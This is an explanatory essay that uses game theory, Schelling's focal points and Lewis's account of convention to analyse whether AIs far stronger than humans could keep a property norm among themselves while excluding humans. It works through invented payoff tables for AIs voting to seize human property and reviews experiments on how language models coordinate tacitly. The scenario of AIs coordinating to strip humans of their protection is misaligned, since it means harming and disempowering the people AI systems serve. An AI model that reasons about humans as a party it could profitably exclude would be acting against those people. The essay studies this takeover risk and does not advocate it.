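# Focal points, precedent and whether norms protecting the weak can exclude humans

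## The dispute and the basic terms

A protection norm is a rule against killing or robbing certain parties that holds because everyone expects everyone else to keep it. Its scope is the set of parties it covers. Writers on the long-run risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether AIs far stronger than humans could keep such a norm among themselves while dropping humans from its scope, and whether doing so would endanger the AIs. Both sides draw on game theory and the philosophy of convention, and most of the ideas they use are older than the debate about AI.

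Suppose that a dozen AIs of very unequal ability run nearly all industry and command nearly all the force in the world. An AI could do any human's job better and more cheaply, but humans own land, bonds and company shares and live on the income. One body of law, dating from when humans ran the economy, forbids theft and killing and covers humans and AIs alike. One of the AIs proposes an amendment under which the law would cover only AIs and the twelve would divide what the humans own. The humans could not stop them. An exclusion, such as this amendment, removes a party from the scope of a norm that used to cover it.

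An AI that agrees to take the humans' property gets a share of it, but also helps show everyone that a party can lose its protection once a strong enough group stands to profit. After the vote, the weakest of the twelve is the weakest party left under the law. If better AIs keep arriving, it will one day earn nothing from its work and live on its savings, as the humans did. An AI that expects this has reason to invest less and to arm itself, and even the strongest AIs then lose some trade. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that this kind of danger would give AIs reason to leave human property alone.

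The amendment might also be safe for all twelve. It draws the line by type of agent (a kind boundary), and each AI can see that it falls on the protected side. Anyone proposing a second exclusion would have to draw a new line among the AIs and find allies who trusted that it would not move again. If everyone expects that no AI will be excluded, the kind boundary is a stopping point, and the weakest AI loses nothing by voting yes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that AIs could rob humans and respect one another's property without contradiction.

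### Many AIs, or one

The case of the twelve is only one version of the argument. No AI in this version is stronger than all the others combined, so each depends on the others for its safety now. The danger comes from neighbours who were there for the vote and remember how it went.

The other version concerns a dominant agent, one that *is* stronger than all others combined. It can take what humans own without asking anyone, and no neighbour can punish it. Assadi grants that there is no coordination problem where only one agent matters. The argument then has to rest on the possibility that a successor, meaning a later agent that comes to hold power over the dominant agent, might treat it as it had treated humans. This mechanism is different and seems more fragile. A neighbour can refuse to trade tomorrow with an AI that robs someone today, but a successor does not exist yet when the robbery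 happens, and once it holds power it may need nothing from its predecessor. A finding that near-equals can keep a rule among themselves is therefore little evidence that an agent without equals would keep it.

Nobody knows which of the two situations is more likely. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this hard to call and adds that several AIs might together build a single agent to represent their combined goals, which would turn a world of many AIs into a world of one.

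Both versions appeal to self-interest alone. The question is whether AIs with no concern for humans would still have reason to spare them. According to Assadi, the security of property requires neither affection nor shared values, and the reasoning should apply even to an AI that wants only paperclips, since it too could own things and lose them. Any kindness AIs felt towards humans would be a further reason for restraint, but an AI with a strong enough wish to harm humans might do so despite the risk to itself.

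### Coordination games and equilibrium

In a coordination game, the players gain by matching their actions and can match them in more than one way. The entry *Convention* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, and do not care which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they do not.

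A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is strict when any such change would leave the player worse off. The diners are in a strict equilibrium if they both go to Luigi's or both go to Fabio's. The payoffs do not favour either restaurant, so each diner goes wherever he expects to find the other.

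The amendment can take the same form if the twelve AIs are reduced to two of equal strength. Each AI decides which rule to back, by force if necessary. An AI that backs "protect everyone" resists the robbery of anyone. An AI that backs "protect only AIs" robs humans and leaves the other AI alone. Each AI's own property is worth 2 to it. The humans' property is worth another 2, which the AIs split if they both take part. If they back different rules, they fight and both end with nothing. The numbers are invented, and AI 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

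| | AI 2 backs "protect everyone" | AI 2 backs "protect only AIs" |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 backs "protect everyone"** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **AI 1 backs "protect only AIs"** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching combinations are strict equilibria. An AI that switched alone would fall from 2 to 0 if both had been protecting everyone, and from 3 to 0 if both had been protecting only AIs. The AIs are richer under the narrower rule, but the wider rule can last indefinitely because an AI that would like to rob the humans expects the other to resist. The humans have no row or column because they are too weak to affect the result, and the payoffs don't include their losses.

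An AI's choice in this game depends on what it expects the other AI to do. If AI 1 thinks that AI 2 will back "protect everyone" with probability *x*, then AI 1 gets 2*x* on average from backing that rule and 3(1 − *x*) from backing the other. The first is larger when *x* is above 3/5. So an AI with no interest in humans will still back the rule that protects them if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other AI will do the same.

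The argument for many AIs depends heavily on the zeros in the table. Suppose that AI 2 would not rob humans itself but would let AI 1 do so. AI 1 could then take everything the humans own and finish with 4. It would do better by robbing them whatever AI 2 chose, the same would hold for AI 2, and "protect only AIs" would be the only equilibrium left. The argument therefore needs AIs that would punish one another for robbing humans. The punishment need not be war. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) describes a legal order without a central enforcer, in which ordinary members punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations, and a shared scheme defines what counts as an offence. Much of the dispute is about whether AIs would shun another AI for robbing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think that they most likely would not.

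Some conflicts have only one equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humans and AIs under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Reassurance doesn't help in this game, because a player who is certain that the other side will keep the peace still gains by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose changing the incentives by letting AIs own property and make contracts. In the table above, the players are AIs facing other AIs, and a change in expectations is enough to change what they do, even if the payoffs stay the same.

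### Common knowledge and convention

AI 1's choice depends on what it expects AI 2 to do, which depends on what AI 2 expects AI 1 to do, and so on. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge therefore settles every level of these expectations at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first full philosophical analysis of the idea to David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969).

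Law can supply common knowledge. Dragu and Polborn (2013) consider officials whose government orders them to violate someone's rights, and who each have to guess what their colleagues will do. If everyone knows the gist of human rights law, and knows that the others know it, the law can coordinate those guesses. The law over the twelve AIs would work the same way, by marking the robbery of a human as an act that the others will resist. A secret theft from one human would not change anyone's expectations, but an open vote to amend the law could change everyone's in a day, because the vote would also be common knowledge.

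Lewis used common knowledge to say what a convention is. On his definition, a regularity *R* in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention when the following is true, and is common knowledge among them, every time the situation comes up:

1. All of them follow *R*.
2. Each expects the rest to follow it.
3. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
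4. Provided that all or all but one follow *R*, each of them wants everyone to follow it.
5. There is some other regularity, *R′*, incompatible with *R*, about which each would feel the same way if all or all but one were following it.

Driving on the right is the usual example. In the two-AI table, "protect everyone" and "protect only AIs" can each be a convention in this sense, with the other as its *R′*. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative, as in an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). AIs that had never thought of dropping humans from the law could be in that position until one of them proposed it.

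Rules of property do not fit Lewis's definition perfectly. In the eighteenth century, David Hume explained property as a convention that gives people stable possession of what they acquire, but the economist Robert Sugden objects that such rules need not solve a coordination problem. The rule "fight for what you already hold, and give way over what others hold" sustains itself as long as a newcomer would lose more by fighting than by giving way. Yet each party would be happiest if everyone else always gave way, so the rule fails Lewis's fourth clause. The objection does little to weaken either side of the dispute about AIs, because both need only a rule that nobody gains by breaking alone and a rival rule that could have held in its place.

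### What a first exclusion costs

The payoff of 3 for robbing the humans assumes that no further exclusion follows. If excluding humans makes another exclusion possible, and an AI has probability *p* of losing everything in it, that AI's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) under the narrower rule, compared with a certain 2 under the wider one. The AI can therefore expect to do worse under the narrower rule when *p* is greater than one third.

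The risk needed to deter an AI from excluding humans depends on how much the humans own. If an AI's share of the seized property would be *g* times its present wealth, and it values every unit of property equally, exclusion pays only while the risk *p* is below *g*/(1 + *g*). An AI that would gain 1 percent should refuse at a risk of about 1 percent, while one that would multiply its wealth by ten could accept a risk of nearly 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the second case in mind, since they picture a law under which humans own almost everything on Earth.

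The risk also makes an AI hold more firmly to the existing rule. With *p* at one half, the narrower rule is worth 1.5, and an AI will go on defending humans unless it puts the chance that the other AI will do so below about 43 percent. Without the risk, that threshold was 60 percent. But two AIs that had already moved to the narrower rule would be worse off than before, and because 1.5 is still more than 0, neither would gain by going back alone. If each exclusion makes the next more likely in this way, until few or none have protection, the process is called an unravelling.

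AIs of unequal strength will not agree about *p*. The strongest of the twelve may think it faces almost no risk and expect the full 3, while the weakest expects 1.5 and would rather keep the old law. Each still prefers agreement on either rule to a fight, so the game has the same two equilibria, but the players now prefer different ones. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, finds a related difficulty among citizens who have to police their own government. He models the defence of rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries, which they find hard to resolve without central direction.

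Finally, *p* matters only to the extent that the exclusion raises it. Let *r* be the risk that stronger AIs will rob a weaker one even if humans keep their protection. The weaker AI should then compare 3(1 − *p*) with 2(1 − *r*). If *r* is 40 percent, it should vote against the exclusion only if the exclusion raises the risk above 60 percent. If it believes the stronger AIs will rob it as soon as they can, whatever happened to the humans, then *p* equals *r*, and it does better to take its share.

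## Focal points: why some boundaries stand out

In the game between two AIs, the payoffs allow two rules, and each AI wants to back whichever rule it expects the other to back. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people settle on one solution in such cases. He thought they look for something that stands out, a property called salience. A focal point is the solution that people expect each other to pick because it is salient.

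### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling tried the idea out on students. In the best-known puzzle, two strangers have to meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place or time and cannot contact each other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would have worked just as well as a meeting place, but fewer people would expect a stranger to choose it.

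In another puzzle, people had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, and 36 of 42 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people tossing coins. When people had to tick the same square out of sixteen, 60 percent ticked the top left. When they had to name the same positive number, 40 percent chose 1.

These players do not care which answer they match on. In tacit bargaining, the players want different solutions and cannot communicate. Schelling tested this with a second version of the coin puzzle, in which matching on heads would pay player A $3 and player B $2, matching on tails would pay A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch would pay nothing. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although matching on heads would pay them less than matching on tails. An A and a B drawn at random from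 these groups would match about 58 percent of the time. Schelling thought the B's had to take whatever cue there was.

These were informal trials with small groups. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a controlled version for games without a conflict of interest. They let one group answer questions as it liked and told another to match a partner's answers. People in the second group agreed with each other far more often, sometimes on answers that few in the first group had given. Many later experiments have replicated the result.

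### Why a river can end a retreat

Schelling was mainly interested in conflicts. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) retells his example of two armies advancing towards each other, where each commander wants as much ground as he can get without a battle. They might both stop at a river or a ridge, without communicating, because it strikes each of them as the obvious line. That line may give one army far more land than the other, but the army with less still does better by accepting it than by fighting for a line that the enemy does not expect.

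A salient line also matters when the parties can talk. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) summarises the case of a retreating army that reaches a river. The enemy can see why the army would make a stand there, but if it halts in a field two miles further back, the enemy has no reason to think that the retreat is over and will probably push again. The army may therefore fight harder for the river than those two miles are worth. The attacker also has a reason to stop at the river, because crossing it could convince the other side that the attacker's demands have no limit.

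Round numbers can also serve as focal points in haggling. Schelling thought that a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to knock off the $7.63. In war, both sides can recognise a limit of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Myerson adds the limits that held during the Korean War and states' respect for recognised borders. The status quo also stands out because everyone already knows what it is. A party that gives up part of what it has may find no equally obvious point at which to refuse the next demand.

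All this depends on what lies behind the line. An army with a second river ten miles to its rear can abandon the first and still have an obvious place to stop. Much of the dispute about AIs is over whether a boundary between kinds, such as humans and AIs, would also be an obvious place to stop.

Myerson also applies the idea to ownership. Two people meet over something worth 9. If one claims it and the other gives way, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, each loses 1, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Without any sign of who should give way, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each claiming with probability 9/10. Claiming then yields 9 × 1/10 − 1 × 9/10 = 0 on average, the same as giving way, so neither can expect to gain anything from the object. But if both regard one of them as the owner, that person claims it and gets 9, and the other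 gives way. Property in this model depends on a shared view of who counts as an owner, so a party whom the others stop seeing as an owner has no other protection.

### What makes an option salient

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of four features that can make an option stand out. The option may be the only one with some property, the only one without some property, at the centre, or at an extreme.

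A solution can become a focal point because it is unique, even when people find other solutions more attractive. Suppose two hikers have lost each other on a plain with six identical hills and one lake. Both would rather wait on a hill, but neither knows which hill the other would choose, so they are more likely to meet if they go to the lake. Aharon and colleagues describe such cases mathematically by sorting the possible solutions into classes whose members are equally salient to each player. If exactly one class has a single member, that member can be the focal point even for players who disagree about how striking the other classes are. If the players find different solutions striking and nothing singles one out for both, there may be no focal point.

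People also need some shared background to see the same thing as special. Grand Central Terminal stands out only to people who know it as a meeting place. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe an experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) in which Americans and Indians chose among three colours. Two colours paid the players unequally and the third paid them the same. When the experimenters drew attention to one of the unequal options, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly when the experimenters drew attention to the equal option.

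Being salient doesn't make an outcome fair. In the coin puzzle, player A gets the extra dollar because English speakers say "heads or tails" rather than "tails or heads". Other cues are much more objectionable. The survey by Isoni and colleagues describes a Swedish experiment by Håkan Holm (2000), who told players only whether their opponent was a man or a woman. Each player had a favourite outcome, and both men and women insisted on their own more often when their opponent was a woman. This helped mixed pairs to coordinate, to the women's disadvantage, but made two women more likely to fail to coordinate. The result may partly reflect attitudes to women rather than a search for a cue. The theory of focal points doesn't favour boundaries that protect the weak over boundaries that leave them out.

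A player's prominence can also decide who gets more. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game in which two players could coordinate on either of two outcomes, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. They reached the outcome that favoured the first player in 19 percent of cases. The figure rose to 63 percent when the first player could also leave the game for 100 points, which was worse than either outcome, and to 96 percent when the first player could send a non-binding message. If this carries over to AIs, the one that can speak first or attract the most attention may strongly influence which rule the others expect.

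### Two accounts of the reasoning

An option that stands out to one player is useful only if the other player will choose it too. Theorists have offered two main accounts of how people get from noticing an option to choosing it.

On the level-*k* account, people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a simple matching game, players at every level above 0 choose the option they think people would favour without reflection. On the other account, team reasoning, each player asks what *we* should do, looks for the rule that would serve the group best if everyone followed it, and does their part. If the hikers all like hills, level-*k* reasoning predicts that they will scatter over the six hills, while team reasoning predicts that they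 will meet at the lake.

Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested both accounts in 2010 with around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using fourteen multiple-choice questions in each city. They asked people to pick an answer, guess what a partner would choose, or coordinate with the partner. People who try to coordinate should do about as well as people who guess if level-*k* is right, but could do better if they reason as a team.

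Their measure starts from the chance that two players drawn at random have chosen the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose answer *j*, this chance is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all the answers, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Multiplying it by the number of available answers gives a score that is about 1 when people choose at random. In Amsterdam the average scores were 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham they were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. Guessing there produced nearly as much matching as coordinating, as the level-*k* account predicts. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng conclude that people may reason in either way, depending on the game.

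The choice between the two accounts matters for a protection norm because team reasoning starts from a view of who is on the team. Two AIs that asked what would be best for both of them would choose to rob the humans. They would count the humans' losses only if they already thought of humans as part of the team.

### When players want different solutions

Schelling expected a salient cue to work even when it favours one side. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a very small conflict of interest can disrupt its effect. They asked subjects to choose between meeting a partner at the famous Sears Tower and at another Chicago skyscraper. When meeting at either building was worth $100 to both players, 90 percent of 60 subjects chose the Sears Tower. When one building was worth $101 to the first player and $100 to the second, and the other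 building was worth the reverse, only 60 percent of 99 subjects chose it. Two people drawn at random would meet 82 percent of the time in the first group and about 52 percent of the time in the second. The instructions in the paper's web appendix asked subjects only to imagine the game, so the extra dollar was hypothetical.

Crawford and colleagues found the same fall in games with the labels X and Y, where X was the salient choice. In the unequal games below, each option favoured a different player.

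| Payoffs from matching | Players who chose X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

With 10 cents at stake, players did worse than if they had tossed coins. The level-*k* account can explain this if players who do not think ahead go for the larger payoff, while players who think one step ahead expect this and give way. Two players of the same type then fail to coordinate. Team reasoners would have ignored the 10 cents and chosen X.

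Raising the stakes does not seem to help when each player prefers a different label. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied payoffs between a tenth and three times the usual size, and found that higher stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label only when their payoffs were equal.

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) used a game that looks more like a property dispute, and salience helped players more there. Two players see a board with a base for each of them and two valuable discs. Each secretly claims discs, and if they claim the same one, both get nothing. In some games each disc lay closer to one player's base, and in others the positions did not suggest who should take which disc. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

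| Values of the two discs | With a closer disc for each player | Without this cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

People divided the discs by closeness although nobody had told them to, and some accepted the smaller share as a result. But closeness became a less useful cue as the values of the discs grew more unequal, and it made no significant difference when the discs were worth 10 and 1.

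Disagreement about which solution to choose seems to hinder coordination more than inequality itself does. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two with a game in which a couple have to meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and the same partner enjoys the evening more at either. People coordinated better in this game, even when one partner received 17 and the other 4, than when each partner preferred a different restaurant. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports a newer experiment with discs on a board, in which players claimed near discs more often than far ones. Most players without an obviously best claim asked for a share that left no money unused and minimised inequality. Some players whom the cue favoured did not take advantage of it.

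These players could not communicate, but AIs deciding on a law presumably could. Schelling argued that talk would not remove the need for a focal point. If negotiations have a deadline, each side must at the last moment act on its guess about the other, and both can foresee this from the start. In a later interview with the Richmond Fed, he said that open negotiations also need something to bring people to a common expectation. The evidence only partly supports him. In a 2014 experiment that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe, players had 90 seconds to make claims that both could see. They tried first to leave no money unclaimed and then to keep the shares as equal as they could. Closeness affected the result only when several divisions did equally well on both counts, and then it settled who got the larger share.

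This is a problem for the hope that a familiar boundary will protect humans. When one solution is better for every player, people overwhelmingly choose it, so the higher payoff from "protect only AIs" may make that rule stand out more than the old law. If the weaker AIs fear that they will lose protection next, the AIs will disagree about which rule is better, and labels work worst when players disagree in this way. But the experiments mostly involved strangers who played once for small sums. None of them had lived for years under one of the two rules or had seen someone suffer for breaking it.

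### Do language models see the same focal points?

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models, asking each question 90 times and shuffling the order of the answers. The table compares the human scores with those of two model families, Llama from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. A score of about 1 again means random choice.

| | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
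|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat the humans almost everywhere. But people agree far more when they are trying to agree than when they are only picking, while the models agree nearly as much either way. Much of the models' success may therefore come from similar habits rather than from reasoning about a partner. Models from one family naturally share more of these habits. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, humans did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

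More reasoning did not help either. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer, more elaborate justification and then chose the first answer on the list. Being first on the list can't serve as a focal point when another player sees the list in a different order.

The models' focal points also differed from people's. Asked to choose among five times of the week, people trying to match a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is a prime number. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida by a large margin, while a model told to choose the option most unlike the others mostly chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. That model's coordination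 score was 2.86, and the human score was 2.88. The score only measures agreement within a group, and people and this model would seldom have chosen the same option.

Such differences can shrink when a model knows who its partner is. When the experimenters told each model that it and its partner were both from the city in question, the scores rose and generally matched or passed the human ones. For the guessing and coordinating tasks, the new instructions also changed the partner from another language model to a human, so either change could explain the gain. On the question about North America, thinking about culture made no difference.

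Aharon and colleagues also tried a version of the game with discs, in which models played against the recorded choices of university students. GPT-oss-120B usually avoided disputed claims and did about as well as a program designed to cooperate. The students' choices would have earned an average of 32.0 points against GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while the two models' own scores were almost the same. So a stronger model does not necessarily leave its partner with less, at least when a dispute hurts both sides.

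*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers some games between models and people, whereas none of the work above involved live play. Models coordinated better when the experimenters asked them to predict the other player's move before choosing their own, and people were then more likely to think they were playing with a human. The survey also warns that extra information in the prompt can easily change how models play. Aharon and colleagues' main results come from open-weight models well behind the current frontier, so they may be a poor guide to stronger systems.

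A protection norm can hold among AIs only if they all see the same boundary, whether or not humans see it too. AIs built by one developer might easily agree on a boundary, while AIs from several developers might not agree on any. The boundary that AIs expect one another to defend could also differ from the one that seems obvious to the humans who depend on the norm.

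## Precedent: what one exclusion teaches those who watch it

Schelling's students had only the puzzle itself to guide them, but people who have met a problem before usually do whatever worked last time. A precedent is a past act that changes what people expect to be done in cases they see as similar. If the twelve AIs voted to exclude humans, every AI would remember the vote, and each AI's safety would depend on what the others had learned from it.

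### How a past act selects an equilibrium

David Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience, in which one of several equilibria stands out because the players reached it last time. His example, which Sugden retells in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system once cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. Either person could restore the connection by calling back, as long as the other waited. If both called, each found the line busy. In Oberlin, the original caller called back. Residents remembered this from earlier calls and assumed the other person did too, so they followed the same pattern. Each success gave them another reason to expect it next time.

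Lewis relied on the observation that people tend to repeat what succeeded before when they have no strong reason to do otherwise. He did not try to prove that doing so is rational. A player without this tendency can still follow precedent if it expects the others to have it, so a precedent can influence an AI that has no attachment to tradition.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstructed Lewis's theory more formally and emphasised that it rests on an explicit account of how agents reason. In the case of the amendment, the vote is common knowledge among the AIs, and AI 1 concludes from it that AIs will respect one another's property. To predict what AI 2 will do, AI 1 must also assume that AI 2 has drawn the same conclusion, which the vote alone cannot guarantee. The AIs need shared standards of inductive inference, meaning rough agreement about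 what a past case is evidence for. If AI 1 thinks the vote was about humans and AI 2 thinks it was about weakness, they will have no common expectation about what comes next.

*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single individual can have conventions, which coordinate its past and future selves. If that is right, a dominant agent could set precedents for itself, even without a second party.

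Precedent works differently in law. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that a court bound by precedent must follow an earlier decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong. Philosophers disagree about why past decisions should have such force, or whether they have any rational force at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. In a coordination game, past decisions matter simply because each player wants to do what the others expect. The AIs would have no duty to follow the vote, and would use it only to forecast one another's behaviour.

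### One act fits many rules

No two situations are exactly alike, so following a precedent means deciding which similarities count. Lewis admitted that there are always innumerable analogies to choose from. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used an invented word, "grue", to show how serious this difficulty is. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or examines it later and finds it blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about emeralds examined after that date. Likewise, the vote fits the rules "exclude humans" and "exclude humans this year and the weakest AI next year" equally well.

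Lewis answered that people mostly notice the same analogies, which they call natural, and ignore the rest. This is a claim about human psychology and, as with focal points, it may not hold for AIs. It also eliminates only the bizarre rules, so several natural ones may remain.

Courts face the same choice. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, written for a 2018 symposium, Schauer argues that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so judges decide which cases to treat as alike rather than discovering that they are. For example, Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception, but in *Roe v. Wade* he accepted that decision as precedent and applied it to abortion, although contraception and abortion plainly differ. The Legal Realists, a school of American legal scholars, went further and argued that judges usually decide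 what outcome they want, then search the many past cases for one that supports it. A strong AI that wanted a weaker one's property could search the history of exclusions in the same way.

Sugden describes a new resident of Oberlin who has made four calls that were cut off, and who successfully called back each time. He might learn "I call back" or "the caller calls back". The first comes to mind more easily, but it will fail the first time a call from somebody else is cut off. An AI unharmed by the vote could make the same mistake by learning "they leave me alone" when the others had learned "they leave the strong alone".

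Sugden thinks the newcomer can work out which rule is more likely. A large town is unlikely to have a rule about him in particular, and a workable rule has to use information that both parties have. This favours a boundary between AIs and humans, because everyone can see which side of it an agent is on. Strength is harder to observe, and an AI may have good reason to exaggerate it.

### Three rules that fit the exclusion of humans

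After the vote, a weak AI might consider three rules the others could be following: exclude other kinds, exclude those who cannot retaliate, and exclude those who no longer produce anything. It gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.

| Rule | Probability before the vote | After the AIs exclude humans | After they also exclude a weak, obsolete AI |
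|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude other kinds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Exclude those who cannot retaliate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Exclude those who no longer produce | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

To update these figures, the AI multiplies each one by the probability of the observed act under that rule, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Humans are of another kind, cannot retaliate and no longer produce, so their exclusion is equally likely under all three rules and the figures do not change. An AI that is both weak and obsolete is safe if the rule is to exclude other kinds but at risk under the other two rules, so its risk is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. In the game between two AIs, exclusion was the better choice as long as the risk was below one third, so this AI would narrowly prefer to exclude humans.

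The three probabilities assume that the AIs are following *some* rule of exclusion. Before the vote, the weak AI might have thought there was a 0.8 chance that nobody would ever lose protection, and divided the remaining 0.2 among the three rules. Its risk would then have been 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The vote shows that a party can lose protection, which raises the risk to 0.3, but it gives the AI no information about which party will be next.

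The exclusion of one old AI would be much more informative. If everyone regards that AI as the same kind of agent as the rest, "exclude other kinds" cannot explain its exclusion, and the probabilities of the other two rules rise to 0.67 and 0.33. Another weak, obsolete AI would then be at risk under both remaining rules, and the risk to an AI that is weak but still productive would rise from 0.2 to 0.67. If the old AI had still been doing useful work when the others excluded it, only the rule about retaliation would be left.

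The reasons AIs give for an exclusion can also change the probabilities. Lawyers disagree about how much such reasons matter. In the traditional English view, as Schauer describes it, the reason behind a decision fixed its scope as a precedent. Arthur Goodhart argued that the scope depends on the important facts of the case and its result, and Larry Alexander argues that the exact words of the decision govern later cases. Onlookers who only want to forecast behaviour can treat a stated reason as evidence and ask how likely the AIs would be to give it under each rule.

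If the AIs announce that humans lost protection because they are not AIs, the weak, obsolete AI should be only slightly reassured. AIs that meant to exclude only non-AIs would say this with probability perhaps 0.9. AIs that meant to rob their weaker neighbours later might also say it, to keep them calm, with probability perhaps 0.6. The risk to the weak AI then falls from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.22.

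An announcement that humans lost protection because they no longer produce anything would have a larger effect. If AIs that exclude humans for this reason would say so with probability 0.8, and AIs following either of the other rules would say it with probability 0.05, the risk to the weak, obsolete AI rises to 0.09/0.125, or 0.72. The announcement is strong evidence because AIs following another rule would have little reason to alarm obsolete AIs.

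Sugden observes that people who draw conclusions about a convention help to create what they are trying to predict, whereas emeralds stay green whatever anyone expects. If each AI thinks that the others will read the vote as "exclude other kinds", each has reason to defend its fellow AIs, which makes that reading correct. The probability of 0.7 could rise towards 1 without any new evidence, or fall if the AIs began to doubt one another.

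### Do precedents carry over to new games?

Economists have tested whether people who settle on an equilibrium in one game look for a similar one in the next. Many of these experiments use the stag hunt, in which two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, the best outcome for both, while a hunter who doubts the other can safely catch a hare alone. Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio (2000) had people play a long series of stag hunts, changing the payoffs and the positions of the equilibria each time so that nobody could simply repeat an action. Whenever a convention emerged, it was to hunt the stag, whereas economists at the time expected people who played the same stag hunt repeatedly to settle for the safer choice.

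In *Coordination and Transfer* (2017), Cooper and Van Huyck repeated this experiment and then moved the same people to a very different game. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts, followed by 14 games in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned most by matching a particular one of the other seven choices, such as the lowest or the fourth lowest, and everyone earned more if the whole group chose high numbers. Players who had been through the stag hunts chose higher numbers than players who had not, especially in groups that had learned to hunt the stag. Players' earliest choices in the stag hunts were poor predictors of what they did later, so they seem to have learned a general principle and applied it to the new game.

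After the stag hunts, two groups of eight in the study played a harder game, in which each player's earnings depended on the lowest number anyone chose. Both groups had learned to hunt the stag, but in the new game they quickly fell back to the safe, low numbers. If each player has an 80 percent chance of cooperating, a player in a stag hunt has an 80 percent chance of a cooperative partner, but the chance that seven other players all cooperate is only 21 percent (0.8⁷). So precedent will do less to support a norm that fails as soon as one AI abandons it than one that a few AIs can enforce.

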